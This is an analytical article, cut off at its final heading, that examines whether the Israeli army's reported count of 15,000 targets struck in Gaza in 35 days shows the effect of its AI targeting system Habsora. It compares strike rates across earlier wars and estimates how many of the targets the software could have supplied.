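# Do the Israeli army's 15,000 targets in 35 days show the effect of AI targeting in Gaza?

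## What the Israeli army said, and how it became a claim about AI

Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") is a computer system that helps the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) find targets by combining intelligence data and suggesting buildings and other physical objects that an analyst might mark for attack. In November 2023, the IDF reported that it had struck more than 12,000 targets in the Gaza war by 2 November and more than 15,000 by 10 November. Many readers have since taken these figures as a measure of Habsora's effect, reasoning that only AI could have found so many targets so quickly.

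The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. They killed roughly 1,200 people, by the Israeli government's count, and took around 240 captives back to Gaza. Israel responded by bombarding Gaza from air, sea and land, and sent in ground forces at the end of October. By mid-December the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 18,000 Palestinian dead.

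The Targets Directorate, a unit of military intelligence, did much of the work of finding targets. IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) reports that it opened in March 2019 on the orders of Aviv Kohavi, then the new chief of the general staff. It was created because the air force had run out of targets in earlier wars after hitting everything it knew about within a few weeks, as Noah Sylvia explains in *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI. The Directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, was supposed to build up a store of approved targets not yet attacked, called a "target bank", before the next war started.

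Habsora is one of the Directorate's tools. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed it, and the IDF (2024) dates its first operational use to an earlier round of fighting in Gaza, in 2021. The Washington Post, which investigated the system in December 2024, described software built on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms. These search a common store of intercepted communications, satellite footage and social media data, and return the coordinates of possible tunnels, rockets and other military objects. One former military leader gave the paper an example: image recognition can pick out tiny changes across years of satellite pictures, which might mean that Hamas has buried a rocket launcher in a field. An analyst then vets the suggestion, and if it survives, a senior officer enters it in the target bank. (Lavender, a system that often comes up alongside Habsora, deals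 with people. Press reports describe it as scoring how likely someone is to belong to an armed group; the IDF calls it a database.)

### The statements of 2 and 10 November

The IDF described Habsora in a statement on 2 November, the 27th day of the war. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* (2023) quotes the passage. The IDF wrote that the system allows it to use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and gives a recommendation to a "researcher", meaning an intelligence analyst. The goal was "a complete match" between what the machine recommends and what the person identifies. The IDF added that the Directorate could pass the resulting targets to the air force and navy, and to ground commanders through an app on their phones. The IDF gave no figure for Habsora's output in this passage.

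The 12,000 figure came out at the same time. News reports from those days suggest that the IDF only mentioned both Habsora and the figure, although later writers have assumed that it credited Habsora with the 12,000. The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI to quickly identify and strike new Hamas targets* first reports that the army's "targets center" had identified some 1,200 new targets during the ground offensive, then about a week old, and that hundreds of soldiers were working on more. It next reports that military intelligence was using AI and automated tools to produce targets quickly and accurately. The total of more than 12,000 targets struck so far appears as a separate item at the end.

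The air force posted its own version on social media. According to Defense Mirror, it attributed the strikes on the 12,000 targets to cooperation between the intelligence division, the air force, the navy and the Southern Command, which runs operations in Gaza. The post also mentioned the 1,200, as targets "criminalized during the fighting", presumably a literal translation of the army's term for establishing that something is a legitimate target.

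So the only number that the IDF tied to finding new targets was 1,200, a tenth of the number struck, and it covered the whole Directorate's work, not that of one piece of software. It shouldn't be taken as the Directorate's total since 7 October. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, an Israeli news report based on the same announcement, reports that the Directorate started the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and had since tripled the list. The two accounts are consistent if the 1,200 covers only the week of the ground offensive, as The Times of Israel reported.

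The Ynetnews article also shows how early the figure's meaning began to change. In the headline, over 12,000 targets were "identified", but in the body the same 12,000 were struck. The first quantity measures intelligence work and the second measures bombing, and they can differ because an army can identify a target and never attack it, or attack one it identified years ago. The article describes the Directorate's work admiringly and in detail, even naming an app that assigns bombs to targets, but it doesn't mention Habsora or AI.

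Eight days later, on 10 November, the army announced in the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) that it had struck over 15,000 "terror targets" in Gaza since the beginning of the war and had located 6,000 weapons. It listed command centers, rocket sites, weapons depots, launch posts, tunnels and Hamas fighters among the targets of recent days, and credited coordination between air, naval and ground forces, "guided by intelligence and infantry". The update did not mention AI. JNS's *IDF has struck 15,000-plus terror targets in first month of war* (2023), a news report of the announcement, likewise attributed the army's successes to "precise intelligence".

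The IDF's text doesn't mention "35 days" either; that figure comes from counting 7 October as day one. Dividing 15,000 by 35 gives a strike rate of about 430 targets a day. This rate, more than anything the IDF had written about its software, seemed to call for an explanation.

### The +972 argument

The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published the explanation on 30 November in *'A mass assassination factory'*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It draws on interviews with seven people who work or used to work in Israeli intelligence, among them staff of military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. The sources who described the army's target files spoke anonymously. The reporters also used Palestinian testimony, data from Gaza and official Israeli statements.

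+972 Magazine links the count to AI in a short passage. It compares the 15,000 targets in 35 days with the totals from the four previous major operations in Gaza, which were all far lower (the highest, from 51 days of fighting in 2014, was between 5,266 and 6,231). It then cites intelligence sources who had served in those operations. They recalled that after three weeks of strikes in 2014, and ten days in 2021, at a rate of 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had no targets of military value left. The magazine wrote that the reason the army had still not run out after nearly two months of much heavier bombardment "may lie" in the IDF's statement of 2 November about Habsora.

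In earlier wars, the Israeli air force ran out of targets to bomb. On this account, Habsora kept that from happening again. This leaves open why the army wanted to bomb at such a rate, which is a question about its orders rather than its software.

The magazine had some direct support for the idea. One source told it that Habsora handles amounts of data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process". Others described automatic recommendations to attack the homes of suspected militants, including quite junior ones, and a former officer used the phrase "mass assassination factory". Kohavi had also boasted earlier that year about how many targets a day the Directorate could produce with AI. But the magazine gave no count or estimate of how many of the 15,000 targets Habsora had first suggested.

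The sources also differed in how directly they knew what they described. Those who remembered the army running out of targets were speaking from experience. Some of the testimony about the current war is less direct. A security official who had worked on strikes in previous operations said that the homes of junior Hamas members had not regularly been targets then, and that "to my understanding" the army could now mark all of them. The sources seem to be good evidence of how targeting used to work and of the fact that it changed, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the change Habsora caused.

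The opening sentence of +972 Magazine's article lists three things that "appear to have contributed" to the destruction: wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on expected civilian deaths, and an AI system, Habsora, that generates more potential targets than before. Other people often took a simpler story from the article.

### From "may lie" to "helped it bomb"

Within days, a 3 December article in Defense Mirror said below its headline that the Gospel "has dramatically increased the number of Targets the IAF attacked in Gaza" (the IAF is the Israeli Air Force). Its evidence was the IDF's statement, the +972 investigation and an old interview with Kohavi, none of which contains a measurement of the Gospel's effect on the number of targets attacked.

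NPR, the American public broadcaster, was more careful, but the order of its report could also mislead readers. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, opened with the pace of the strikes, which he called "astonishing", and a new total of more than 22,000 targets. He then reported that the Israeli military was using AI to select "many of these targets in real-time". In its statement of 2 November, the IDF had written of recommendations to an analyst, and the word "many" does not appear in the passages that news outlets quoted. Much further down, Brumfiel acknowledged that it was unclear how many of the Gospel's targets the army had acted on. A reader who stopped after the second paragraph would have come away fairly sure that AI accounted for the total, without learning that nobody outside the army knew.

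Among academics, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, developed the argument furthest, in an early 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group. She drew on the +972 investigation for its description of a campaign that needs "an unbroken stream of candidate targets" and a system built to provide it, but did not use the totals. She argued that Gaza had changed the case for AI targeting from precision to "accelerating the rate of destruction". Her broader argument takes as its premise what the magazine had offered as a possible answer.

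Suchman relies too heavily on a remark by the IDF spokesperson Daniel Hagari that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", which she treats as an awkward admission for advocates of data-driven targeting. Hagari was talking about the bombing as a whole on 9 October, two days into the war. His remark is good evidence of what the army was trying to do but provides very little information about what Habsora contributed.

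Sylvia, in the RUSI commentary, doubted that any army would give an AI system so large a role. He thought it much more likely that software found patterns in the data while people created the targets, though he still expected such software to speed up the Directorate's work. He had no inside information on how much of the work the software did, and based his view on how hard targeting is and how little soldiers trust military AI.

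The latest and most definite version of the claim appeared in a Washington Post investigation in December 2024. The Post wrote that by Israel's own admission AI had played a big part in targeting in Gaza, and cited the press release of 2 November, in which it said the IDF "announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets". This joins two parts of the announcement that reports at the time had kept separate. The Post also described the release as celebrating "a first-of-its-kind collaboration" that fed intelligence from the target factory to forces on the ground, in the air and at sea. That sounds a lot like the air force's version, which credited cooperation between branches. The Post's sentence about Gospel may be true in the sense that the Directorate contributed to the strikes and Habsora contributed to the Directorate, but it would be just as true if Habsora had suggested 500 of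 the 12,000 targets as if it had suggested 11,000.

The same article contains better evidence than the press release, and it points to a smaller role for Habsora at the start of the war. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that Habsora had refilled the target bank after it ran low, which let the campaign continue without a break. This is testimony for what the magazine had suggested only with the words "may lie". But according to the Post, the army opened the war by drawing on a database it had compiled painstakingly over years, and Habsora then generated "hundreds of additional targets", far fewer than 12,000. The Post also doesn't say when the bank ran low, so the refilling could have happened before 2 November, after 10 November, or over a period that included both dates.

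### The inference, step by step

Discussion of the figures has conflated two claims. The weaker claim is that Habsora helped to find some of the targets that Israel struck. The IDF more or less says this itself, and the count of 15,000 isn't needed to establish it. The stronger claim is that the count shows the effect of AI, meaning that Habsora made the rate of 15,000 targets in 35 days possible. Inferring this from the published figures requires four premises.

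1. The count is sound, and it is comparable with the counts from earlier wars. "Target" has to mean roughly the same thing in 2023 as in 2014 or 2021, and the IDF has to have counted in roughly the same way.
2. The rate was unprecedented. If armies without such software have struck targets as fast, the speed alone is no sign of AI.
3. Habsora supplied the targets, or at least enough of them that the army could not have kept up the rate without it.
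4. Nothing else explains the rate, such as a large stock of targets from before the war, looser rules about what the army may hit, or a decision to use far more firepower.

Without the argument's first two premises, there is nothing that AI is needed to explain. If the third is false, the count is not evidence about Habsora, however high it is. If only the fourth is false, Habsora may still be one cause among several, which is close to what +972 Magazine wrote in its opening sentence.

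## What the figures count, and whether the rate was unprecedented

The IDF's 15,000 is a count of struck targets. Habsora works at the other end of the process: it suggests places, which an analyst may then identify as targets and a senior officer may approve for the target bank. (Targets that soldiers spot in the middle of a battle skip most of these stages.)

The numbers at these stages can differ a lot. *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a US Air Force statistical summary of that year's invasion of Iraq, reports that planners nominated 30,542 aim points and put 25,240 of them on the joint target list, and that coalition aircraft struck just under 20,000. Counting nominations as strikes would overstate the bombing by about half. The running total that the IDF published for Gaza covers only strikes.

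Journalists have confused identifying targets with striking them. The Guardian and a Ynetnews headline described the 12,000 targets as "identified", but the IDF wrote "struck", and the air force wrote "attacked" in the translation in Defense Mirror's *Over 12 000 Targets in Gaza Attacked IDF*. The mistake makes a count of targets bombed look like a measure of the output of Habsora (the Gospel). Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, gave a separate estimate of that output, telling Brumfiel that the Gospel and its associated systems can suggest around 200 targets in 10 to 12 days.

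### Targets and bombs

The number of targets also differs from the number of bombs dropped. On the evening of 12 October, an army spokesman announced that the air force had dropped about 6,000 bombs, weighing 4,000 tons, and that Israel had attacked more than 3,600 targets. That is about 1.7 bombs and 1.1 tons per target. Airwars, a British organization that records civilian harm from air strikes, logged the statement.

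Business Insider's *Israel's air force said it's bombed the Gaza Strip 6,000 times* (2023) counted each bomb as a separate bombing. Three weeks later, CNN instead counted each target as a strike, dividing 11,000 targets by 25 days to get more than 440 "strikes per day". The Indian news agency IANS repeated that figure in *Over 11,000 terrorist targets struck in Gaza since war erupted*. At the first week's ratio, 440 targets would have taken more than 700 bombs. +972 Magazine is also slightly off, because it dates the 6,000 bombs to the first five days, while the announcement came on the sixth. Dividing the bombs by the target count for day five gives 2.2 bombs per target instead of 1.7.

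Targets also vary widely in size. Of the 2,687 that the army had struck by the morning of 11 October, 1,329 were multistory buildings that it said contained Hamas assets, according to military data in The Times of Israel's *IAF hits Gaza on 'unprecedented scale'; Strip's power plant shuts down* (2023). +972 Magazine gives the same 1,329 as "power targets". The IDF (2023) illustrated its total of 1 November with a vehicle carrying anti-tank missiles. Many targets lay close together. The army struck more than 450 within 24 hours in Al-Furqan, a single Gaza City neighborhood, according to an IDF post quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Israeli Defence Forces report 450 Hamas targets hit in Gaza Strip* (2023). The IDF's updates don't define a target, so it isn't clear whether a building hit on two different nights counts as one target or two.

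The usual figure of about 430 targets a day also includes targets hit from the ground and the sea, though aircraft probably hit most of them. In AFP's *Israel strikes over 500 Hamas targets overnight in Gaza* (2023), the army attributes one night's 500 targets to jets, helicopters, other aircraft and artillery. The Times of Israel reported that missile boats had fired on the docks at Khan Younis and Gaza City, and that the army had used a rocket artillery system for the first time since 2006. The IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) of 8 November lists its figure of 14,000 under "combined aerial, ground and naval operations", and a month later the IDF (2023) was still reporting strikes from the sea.

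### How far to trust the count

All these totals come from a party to the war that had reasons to want a large number. One of +972 Magazine's sources thought that senior officers knew they had failed on 7 October and were preoccupied with giving the Israeli public an image of victory.

The American military analyst William Arkin went to Lebanon in 2006 as military adviser to a UN fact-finding mission, after Israel's war that summer with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In *Divine Victory for Whom?*, Arkin (2007) called the IDF's figures "sparing and inconsistent". He also thought the army had settled for measuring its success by the number of things it hit, and that it had "promiscuously" labeled hundreds if not thousands of civilian buildings as Hezbollah structures. If the same happened in Gaza, the 15,000 could be an accurate count of what the army attacked and called a target,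 but it would overstate the number of military objects hit.

Outside data can confirm that the bombardment was extremely heavy, but can't distinguish 15,000 targets from 12,000 or 18,000. Satellite images show damaged buildings, but one bomb can damage several buildings, and a strike on a squad in a field may damage none. Airwars works from reports of civilian harm, so it tends to miss strikes that harmed no civilians. It also keeps copies of the IDF's own daily recaps, which help date the figures but don't verify them. ACLED, which logs violent events around the world, may count a whole night's bombing as a single event.

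### The running total

The count can at least be followed closely for the early days. The Jewish Press (2023) reported on Monday, 9 October that the IDF had attacked more than 1,100 targets since Saturday, 500 of them overnight. The table gives the later counts, with 7 October as day one.

| Date (2023) | Day | Targets struck | Average per day so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 3 | over 1,100 | 367 | The Jewish Press |
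| 11 October | 5 | 2,687 | 537 | The Times of Israel |
| 12 October | 6 | 3,600 | 600 | Business Insider |
| 1 November | 26 | over 11,000 | 423 | IDF |
| 2 November | 27 | over 12,000 | 444 | Defense Mirror |
| 8 November | 33 | over 14,000 | 424 | IDF |
| 10 November | 35 | over 15,000 | 429 | IDF |
| 10 December | 65 | over 22,000 | 338 | IDF |

The army struck an average of 429 targets a day, but the rate varied. Over the first five or six days it struck 540 to 600 a day, and between the Monday and the Wednesday of that week nearly 800 a day. From 12 October to 1 November it struck another 7,400, or about 370 a day. In the nine days to 10 November, with the ground offensive under way, it struck 4,000 more, or about 440 a day. Over the following month the rate fell to about 230 a day, or roughly 300 excluding the week-long pause in the fighting in late November.

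These rates are approximate. From November on, the army gave its totals in round thousands, so a one-day rise from "over 11,000" to "over 12,000" could mean anything from a few targets to almost 2,000. The rounding hardly matters over the full 35 days, because "over 15,000" works out to between about 429 and 457 targets a day.

The figures in the series may also not all count the same thing. At 4 p.m. on 12 October, the IDF (2023) was still reporting "over 2,687 targets attacked" by land, air and sea, evidently the previous morning's figure. Less than two hours later, its spokesman announced 3,600. Business Insider took the 3,600 to count only targets hit by jets and helicopters. If so, the total for all forces was higher, which would make the rate even higher in the first week and lower in the next three.

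So the peak came in the first week, when the pre-war target bank was fullest. That is roughly what one would expect if the army was working through targets it had prepared beforehand, so new software is an unlikely explanation for the fastest bombing of the war. But the pre-war bank doesn't explain why the rate then stayed near 400 a day for another month. +972 Magazine's sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets even though it was bombing much more slowly. The rate also recovered after the November pause. By 10 December the air force alone had struck over 3,500 targets since the fighting resumed, or between 350 and 390 a day.

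Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who has interviewed soldiers and commanders about Unit 8200's use of AI, gave The Washington Post a much higher peak rate. He calculated that the IDF was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Over a full day that would be 2,880 targets, more than the army reported for the first four days combined. The busiest night in the army's press releases was 12 to 13 October, when it struck 750 targets (IDF, 2023). If that night lasted twelve hours, the rate was about one a minute.

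Raz may have had shorter bursts in mind. One wave over Al-Furqan involved dozens of jets and more than 200 targets, and at two a minute it would have taken about an hour and forty minutes, which seems quite possible. He may also have been counting bombs. Firstpost's *How Israel is bombing Gaza every 30 seconds* (2023) gives the same rate for bombings in its headline, but the 6,000 munitions it reports come to only about one every 90 seconds. In any case, we can learn very little from a burst of an hour or two about how many targets the army needed to keep going for five weeks.

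### Earlier wars in Gaza

+972 Magazine gives totals for the four previous major operations in Gaza. Israel struck 3,400 targets in 22 days in 2008–09 (155 a day), 1,500 in eight days in 2012 (188 a day), between 5,266 and 6,231 in 51 days in 2014 (103 to 122 a day), and 1,500 in 11 days in 2021 (136 a day). In 2023 the army struck 429 a day, 2.3 to 4.2 times the earlier rates.

The larger multiple is a bit unfair as a comparison with 2014, because the 51-day average understates the air force's initial pace if it had run out of good targets after three weeks. The pace in the first six days of the 2023 war was about three times that of the short war in 2012.

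Nobody has shown that the IDF counted targets the same way in all five wars, and the two figures for 2014 differ by 18 percent. But the IDF used the same word each time, and it would have had to count more than twice as many targets for the same attacks in 2023 as in 2012 to account for the difference in rates. The rate therefore seems to have been unprecedented for Gaza.

The rate is harder to connect with AI. The IDF says it first used Habsora operationally in the 2021 fighting. It struck fewer targets a day then than in 2012 or 2008–09, when it had no such system. Five wars with different aims are a small sample, but the 2021 rate was similar to the rates in the wars without Habsora.

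### Large air campaigns elsewhere

The 2003 Iraq air campaign is the best-documented comparison, and its strike rate was higher. In *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers*, Robert Dudney (2003), the editor of *Air Force Magazine*, gives the full total from the American summary, 19,898 aim points struck in 30 days. The coalition therefore struck about 663 a day, roughly one and a half times Israel's rate in Gaza, some two decades earlier and with planners working from lists.

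An aim point, or "desired mean point of impact" in American terminology, is the spot where planners want a weapon to land, and a single target such as a large building or an air base may have several. If the average IDF target contained about one and a half aim points, the rate in Gaza would match the rate in Iraq. The number of bombs used per target and per aim point suggests that the two units are fairly close, though. The coalition used 29,199 munitions, about 1.5 per aim point, and Israel used about 1.7 bombs per target in its first six days. The two campaigns also used almost the same number of bombs per day, at 973 in Iraq over the whole month and 1,000 in Gaza over the first six days.

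A better objection is that many of the coalition's targets were easier to find. About 78 percent of the Iraqi aim points were in support of ground forces, and many of those were troops and vehicles in assigned squares of the map called "kill boxes". A pilot can find a tank in the desert without the intelligence work needed to find a weapons store in an apartment block. Excluding the ground-support strikes leaves 4,306 aim points in Iraq, or 144 a day. The Gaza figure needs the same correction, because The Jerusalem Post reported on 11 November that the air force had struck around 5,000 targets in real time to assist ground troops. Subtracting those from the 15,000 leaves about 286 a day, roughly twice the Iraqi figure.

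This narrower comparison supports the view that Gaza was exceptional, but it probably overstates the difference. The American staff included some other categories of target in the ground-support figure, so 144 is a minimum. The coalition's target list also contained 25,240 aim points, or about 840 per day of the campaign. Planners without anything like Habsora could evidently list that many, presumably because they had started well before the war, as the Targets Directorate had.

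The figures for Iraq in 1991 use units too different from the IDF's for a direct comparison. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* counted 41,309 strikes from 16 January to 28 February, about 940 a day, but several strikes could be aimed at one target. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the campaign for Congress, found that destroying a target took an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. An IDF target in October 2023 took about 1.1 tons. A GAO target might be an entire installation, which the IDF could well have counted as dozens of targets.

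The Lebanon war of 2006 is a closer comparison, since the same army was fighting a similar enemy. From Balloons to Drones' *A Low-Cost Way to Defeat Adversaries?*, an article on a site about air power, gives about 7,000 targets, 19,000 bombs and 2,000 missiles. Over the war's 34 days, that is 206 targets a day, a little under half the Gaza rate. The pace seems to have risen toward the end, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air War Over Hezbollah* cites 4,600 targets for the first 26 days, which would leave about 300 a day for the last eight. Israel also used three munitions per target in Lebanon, nearly twice as many as in Gaza. If that means its targets in Gaza were smaller, part of the gap in targets per day comes from what was counted as a target. In the first six days in Gaza, Israel used only about 1.6 times as many munitions per day as it averaged in Lebanon.

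Gaza looks far more extreme when compared with the war against Islamic State. According to Business Insider's *Israel dropped more bombs on Gaza in 6 days* (2023), the US-led coalition's heaviest month was August 2017, when it dropped 5,075 bombs, about half of them on the Syrian city of Raqqa. That is 164 a day, a sixth of the early rate in Gaza. These figures are for bombs rather than targets. The coalition also bombed slowly over several years, so its rate was easy to exceed.

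| Campaign | Unit | Total | Days | Per day | Munitions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza 2008–09 | targets | 3,400 | 22 | 155 | – |
| Gaza 2012 | targets | 1,500 | 8 | 188 | – |
| Gaza 2014 | targets | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 | – |
| Gaza 2021 | targets | 1,500 | 11 | 136 | – |
| Gaza 2023 | targets | 15,000 | 35 | 429 | 1,000 (first six days) |
| Lebanon 2006 | targets | 7,000 | 34 | 206 | 618 |
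| Iraq 2003 | aim points | 19,898 | 30 | 663 | 973 |
| Iraq 1991 | strikes | 41,309 | 44 | 939 | – |
| Islamic State, August 2017 | bombs | 5,075 | 31 | – | 164 |

The rate was therefore unprecedented for Gaza, and probably for Israel's wars with armed groups since 2006, but not for air war in general. The coalition in Iraq in 2003 bombed at least as fast without such software, so speed alone is not a sign of AI. Gaza is far smaller, however. It covers about 140 square miles, less than a thousandth of Iraq's area, so 15,000 targets come to more than 100 per square mile. The speed is less puzzling than how the army could find so many targets in a strip of land where, according to its own veterans, it had twice run out of them.

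## How many of the targets Habsora could have supplied

Nobody outside the Israeli army knows how many of the 15,000 targets began as a suggestion from Habsora. But officials, reporters and a former legal adviser have given several rates at which the army could produce targets, and multiplying each by 35 days gives a rough estimate of how many Habsora could have supplied.

### From data to a strike

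According to the IDF, an analyst has to check each of Habsora's suggestions against the sources behind it and decide whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorized intelligence officer then approves or rejects the target. Five people told The Washington Post that a military lawyer also had to validate it before it entered the target bank. Finally, an operational commander, who plays no part in identifying targets, decides whether to strike. Suggestions can be rejected at every stage, so Habsora would have had to make well over 15,000 to supply 15,000 struck targets.

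According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender, the separate system for people, uses machine learning to score their likely links to armed groups. The software starts with people the army already suspects, finds traits they share, and looks for those traits in the rest of the population. Officers choose the score above which someone can become a target. The IDF, which calls Lavender a database, disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. Human Rights Watch thinks Habsora probably learns in a similar way to Lavender, but less information is available about it.

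Habsora and Lavender overlap on militants' homes, which are buildings that the army marks because of who lives in them. +972 Magazine's sources said that Habsora recommends attacks on such homes, and The Washington Post reported that it uses estimates from the army's other algorithms. Some of Habsora's suggestions may have begun with a name from Lavender. Most of the published rates don't separate the army's tools, so it's simplest to credit Habsora with the output of all of them, though this may overstate its output.

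### Multiplying the published rates

The lowest rate is for routine work in peacetime. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) reports that the Targets Directorate found and approved around 100 targets every ten days, up from 10 before 2019. In his interview with Brumfiel, Tal Mimran estimated the output of the Gospel and its associated systems at 200 suggestions in 10 to 12 days. He compared this with a group of 20 officers, who might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days.

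Aviv Kohavi, the former chief of staff, gave a much higher rate for the 2021 war. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, a mid-2023 interview, he recalled 100 new targets a day, half of which the army attacked. He had just described the whole Directorate, with its hundreds of officers and soldiers, as a "machine" when he made the often-quoted remark that the machine produced the 100 targets. Quoted alone, the remark sounds as if it is about software.

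The highest rate comes from the war. In early November 2023, Ynetnews reported that the Directorate was producing about 150 targets a day on average. That roughly matches the 1,200 new targets that the IDF announced for the first week of the ground offensive, or about 170 a day.

| Rate | Source | Targets per day | Over 35 days | Share of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, approved targets | The Jerusalem Post | 10 | 350 | 2% |
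| Suggestions by the Gospel and related systems | Mimran, in Brumfiel | 17–20 | 580–700 | 4–5% |
| 2021 war, targets attacked | Kohavi, in Ynetnews | 50 | 1,750 | 12% |
| 2021 war, targets produced | Kohavi, in Ynetnews | 100 | 3,500 | 23% |
| 2023 war, targets produced | Ynetnews | 150 | 5,250 | 35% |

None of these figures comes close to 15,000. All but Mimran's also overstate what the software did, because they are rates for the whole Directorate, where people worked with several tools. Mimran's, which covers only the software's own suggestions, is among the lowest.

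Habsora could have supplied more targets than this multiplication gives, however. Three of the five rows describe peacetime or a short war, and the Directorate may have worked much faster after 7 October. The multiplication also starts on that date, so it leaves out any targets Habsora suggested before the war. At the routine rate of ten a day, the Directorate would have approved around 8,700 targets between the end of the 2021 fighting and October 2023, presumably for Lebanon as well as Gaza. If Habsora suggested many of those, it contributed to the first week's bombing through the target bank.

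### Evidence for a faster supply

Two published statements imply that the army was finding new targets much faster than 150 a day. One, in the same Ynetnews article, is that the Directorate had tripled its original list of several thousand targets. If it started with 4,000, it had added 8,000 in 27 days, or nearly 300 a day. Starting with 3,000 would give about 220 a day, and 5,000 about 370. At 150 a day, the list could have tripled only if it had started with about 2,000 targets, which is fewer than "several thousand" usually means.

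The article may have counted targets that other parts of the army found, or the statement that the list tripled may rest on careless arithmetic. The headline describes the 12,000 struck targets as targets identified, and someone could easily have compared that number with the 4,000 targets on the original list and concluded that the list had tripled. But if the statement is right, the Directorate could have supplied 8,000 to 13,000 new targets over the 35 days, which would largely close the gap between the number of targets supplied and the number struck.

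The other statement comes from a senior intelligence official, who told The Jerusalem Post on 2 November that 90 percent of the targets hit through the joint efforts of AI and hundreds of intelligence officials were "being generated and struck in real-time". If that share held for all 11,000 targets he gave for the whole war, the army would have found and struck nearly 10,000 new ones, about 370 a day, and used only 1,100 from its bank. That seems implausible, because the army had several thousand targets ready and struck 3,600 in the first six days.

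The official was probably describing the ground offensive, then a week old. At the average pace of late October, the army would have struck about 9,000 targets before the offensive began on 27 October and another 6,000 by 10 November. By then the air force had counted around 5,000 real-time strikes in support of ground troops, a little over 80 percent of the 6,000 and close to the official's figure.

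The army also needed Habsora least for real-time targets. In one case reported by Ynetnews, a sensor detected an anti-tank squad preparing to fire on Israeli soldiers, and a jet destroyed it within six minutes. The Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), by the law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt, points out that troops under fire from a building don't need Habsora to identify it as a military objective. Schmitt adds that it may not be feasible to use the system against targets that are about to move. He would also be surprised if every planned strike relied on it.

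A rough sum suggests that the army could have reached its total without an extraordinary contribution from Habsora. A bank of 4,000 targets, 150 new ones a day for 35 days, and 5,000 real-time strikes for ground troops add up to 14,250. The last two categories overlap, because the Directorate passed some of its 150 a day straight to the troops, and the 4,000 is a guess at what "several thousand" means. The total could easily be too high by a few thousand. Still, most of these targets come from sources that the army also had in earlier wars, although each supplied fewer targets then.

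### "50 targets a year"

Much of Habsora's reputation rests on a comparison Kohavi made in the same interview. He said the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and now it had created 100 in a day. Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase in the rate.

The baseline of 50 targets a year can't describe the army's whole supply. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken over a century to find at that rate. +972 Magazine's translation of the remark says only that "there were times" when the army would create 50 targets a year. The Washington Post left out this qualification and wrote that before the Gospel, analysts could produce 50 new targets per year.

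Other accounts put the old rate higher. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Directorate's predecessors found 10 targets in ten days, which is about 365 a year. Mimran's figure of 50 to 100 targets in 300 days is close to Kohavi's, but it covers a group of 20 officers, and military intelligence had many such groups. Kohavi may have been thinking of one team, one type of target or an unusually quiet year.

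He also gave a far smaller multiple. In late 2022, JNS quoted him as saying that the army now took "a month or two", depending on the front, to identify as many targets as it used to identify in a year. That is six to twelve times as fast, in line with The Jerusalem Post's factor of ten.

Bob (2023), in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*, reports that the army could confirm a new target in three minutes, where it had once needed 24 hours. That is 480 times as fast, yet the unit's output rose only about tenfold, perhaps because other steps still took as long as before. Bob also reports that in a conflict with Gaza or Lebanon the IDF could double the number of targets in its bank. Doubling a bank of several thousand targets would add about as many as the unit would produce in five weeks at 150 a day.

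### The share in 2021

The 2021 war is the only one for which anyone has published both a number of targets attributed to the army's AI tools and a total, and the published numbers conflict. The Washington Post, citing a talk that a commander of Unit 8200 gave at Tel Aviv University, reports that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets. That would be 30 percent of the 1,500 targets the army struck in all.

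Two Israeli reports of a talk at the same university give a figure of 200. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, a colonel named only as Yoav, who ran the unit's data science and AI work, says that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* also reports a bank of 200 new targets. If the army struck all of them, they made up 13 percent of the total. The 450 could include older targets that analysts had updated with software, but none of the reports explains the difference.

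The 200 targets may not have come from Habsora. Brumfiel attributes about that number to it, but the system Yoav described in most detail finds people by taking a list of known militants and looking for others like them. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Israel Defense credits the 200 targets to Unit 8200's AI tools in general and mentions Habsora only as an earlier system. Mimran's estimate of 200 targets in 10 to 12 days is also so close to Yoav's 200 in a ten-day operation that it may simply be the 2021 result. If so, it is evidence of what the software did in 2021 rather than an independent estimate of what it could do in 2023.

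If the tools had supplied the same share of targets in 2023 as in 2021, they would have supplied between 2,000 and 4,500 of the 15,000. The army had two more years to improve them, so the true share could well have been higher. But the 2021 figures don't support the idea that most targets came from AI.

### The empty bank

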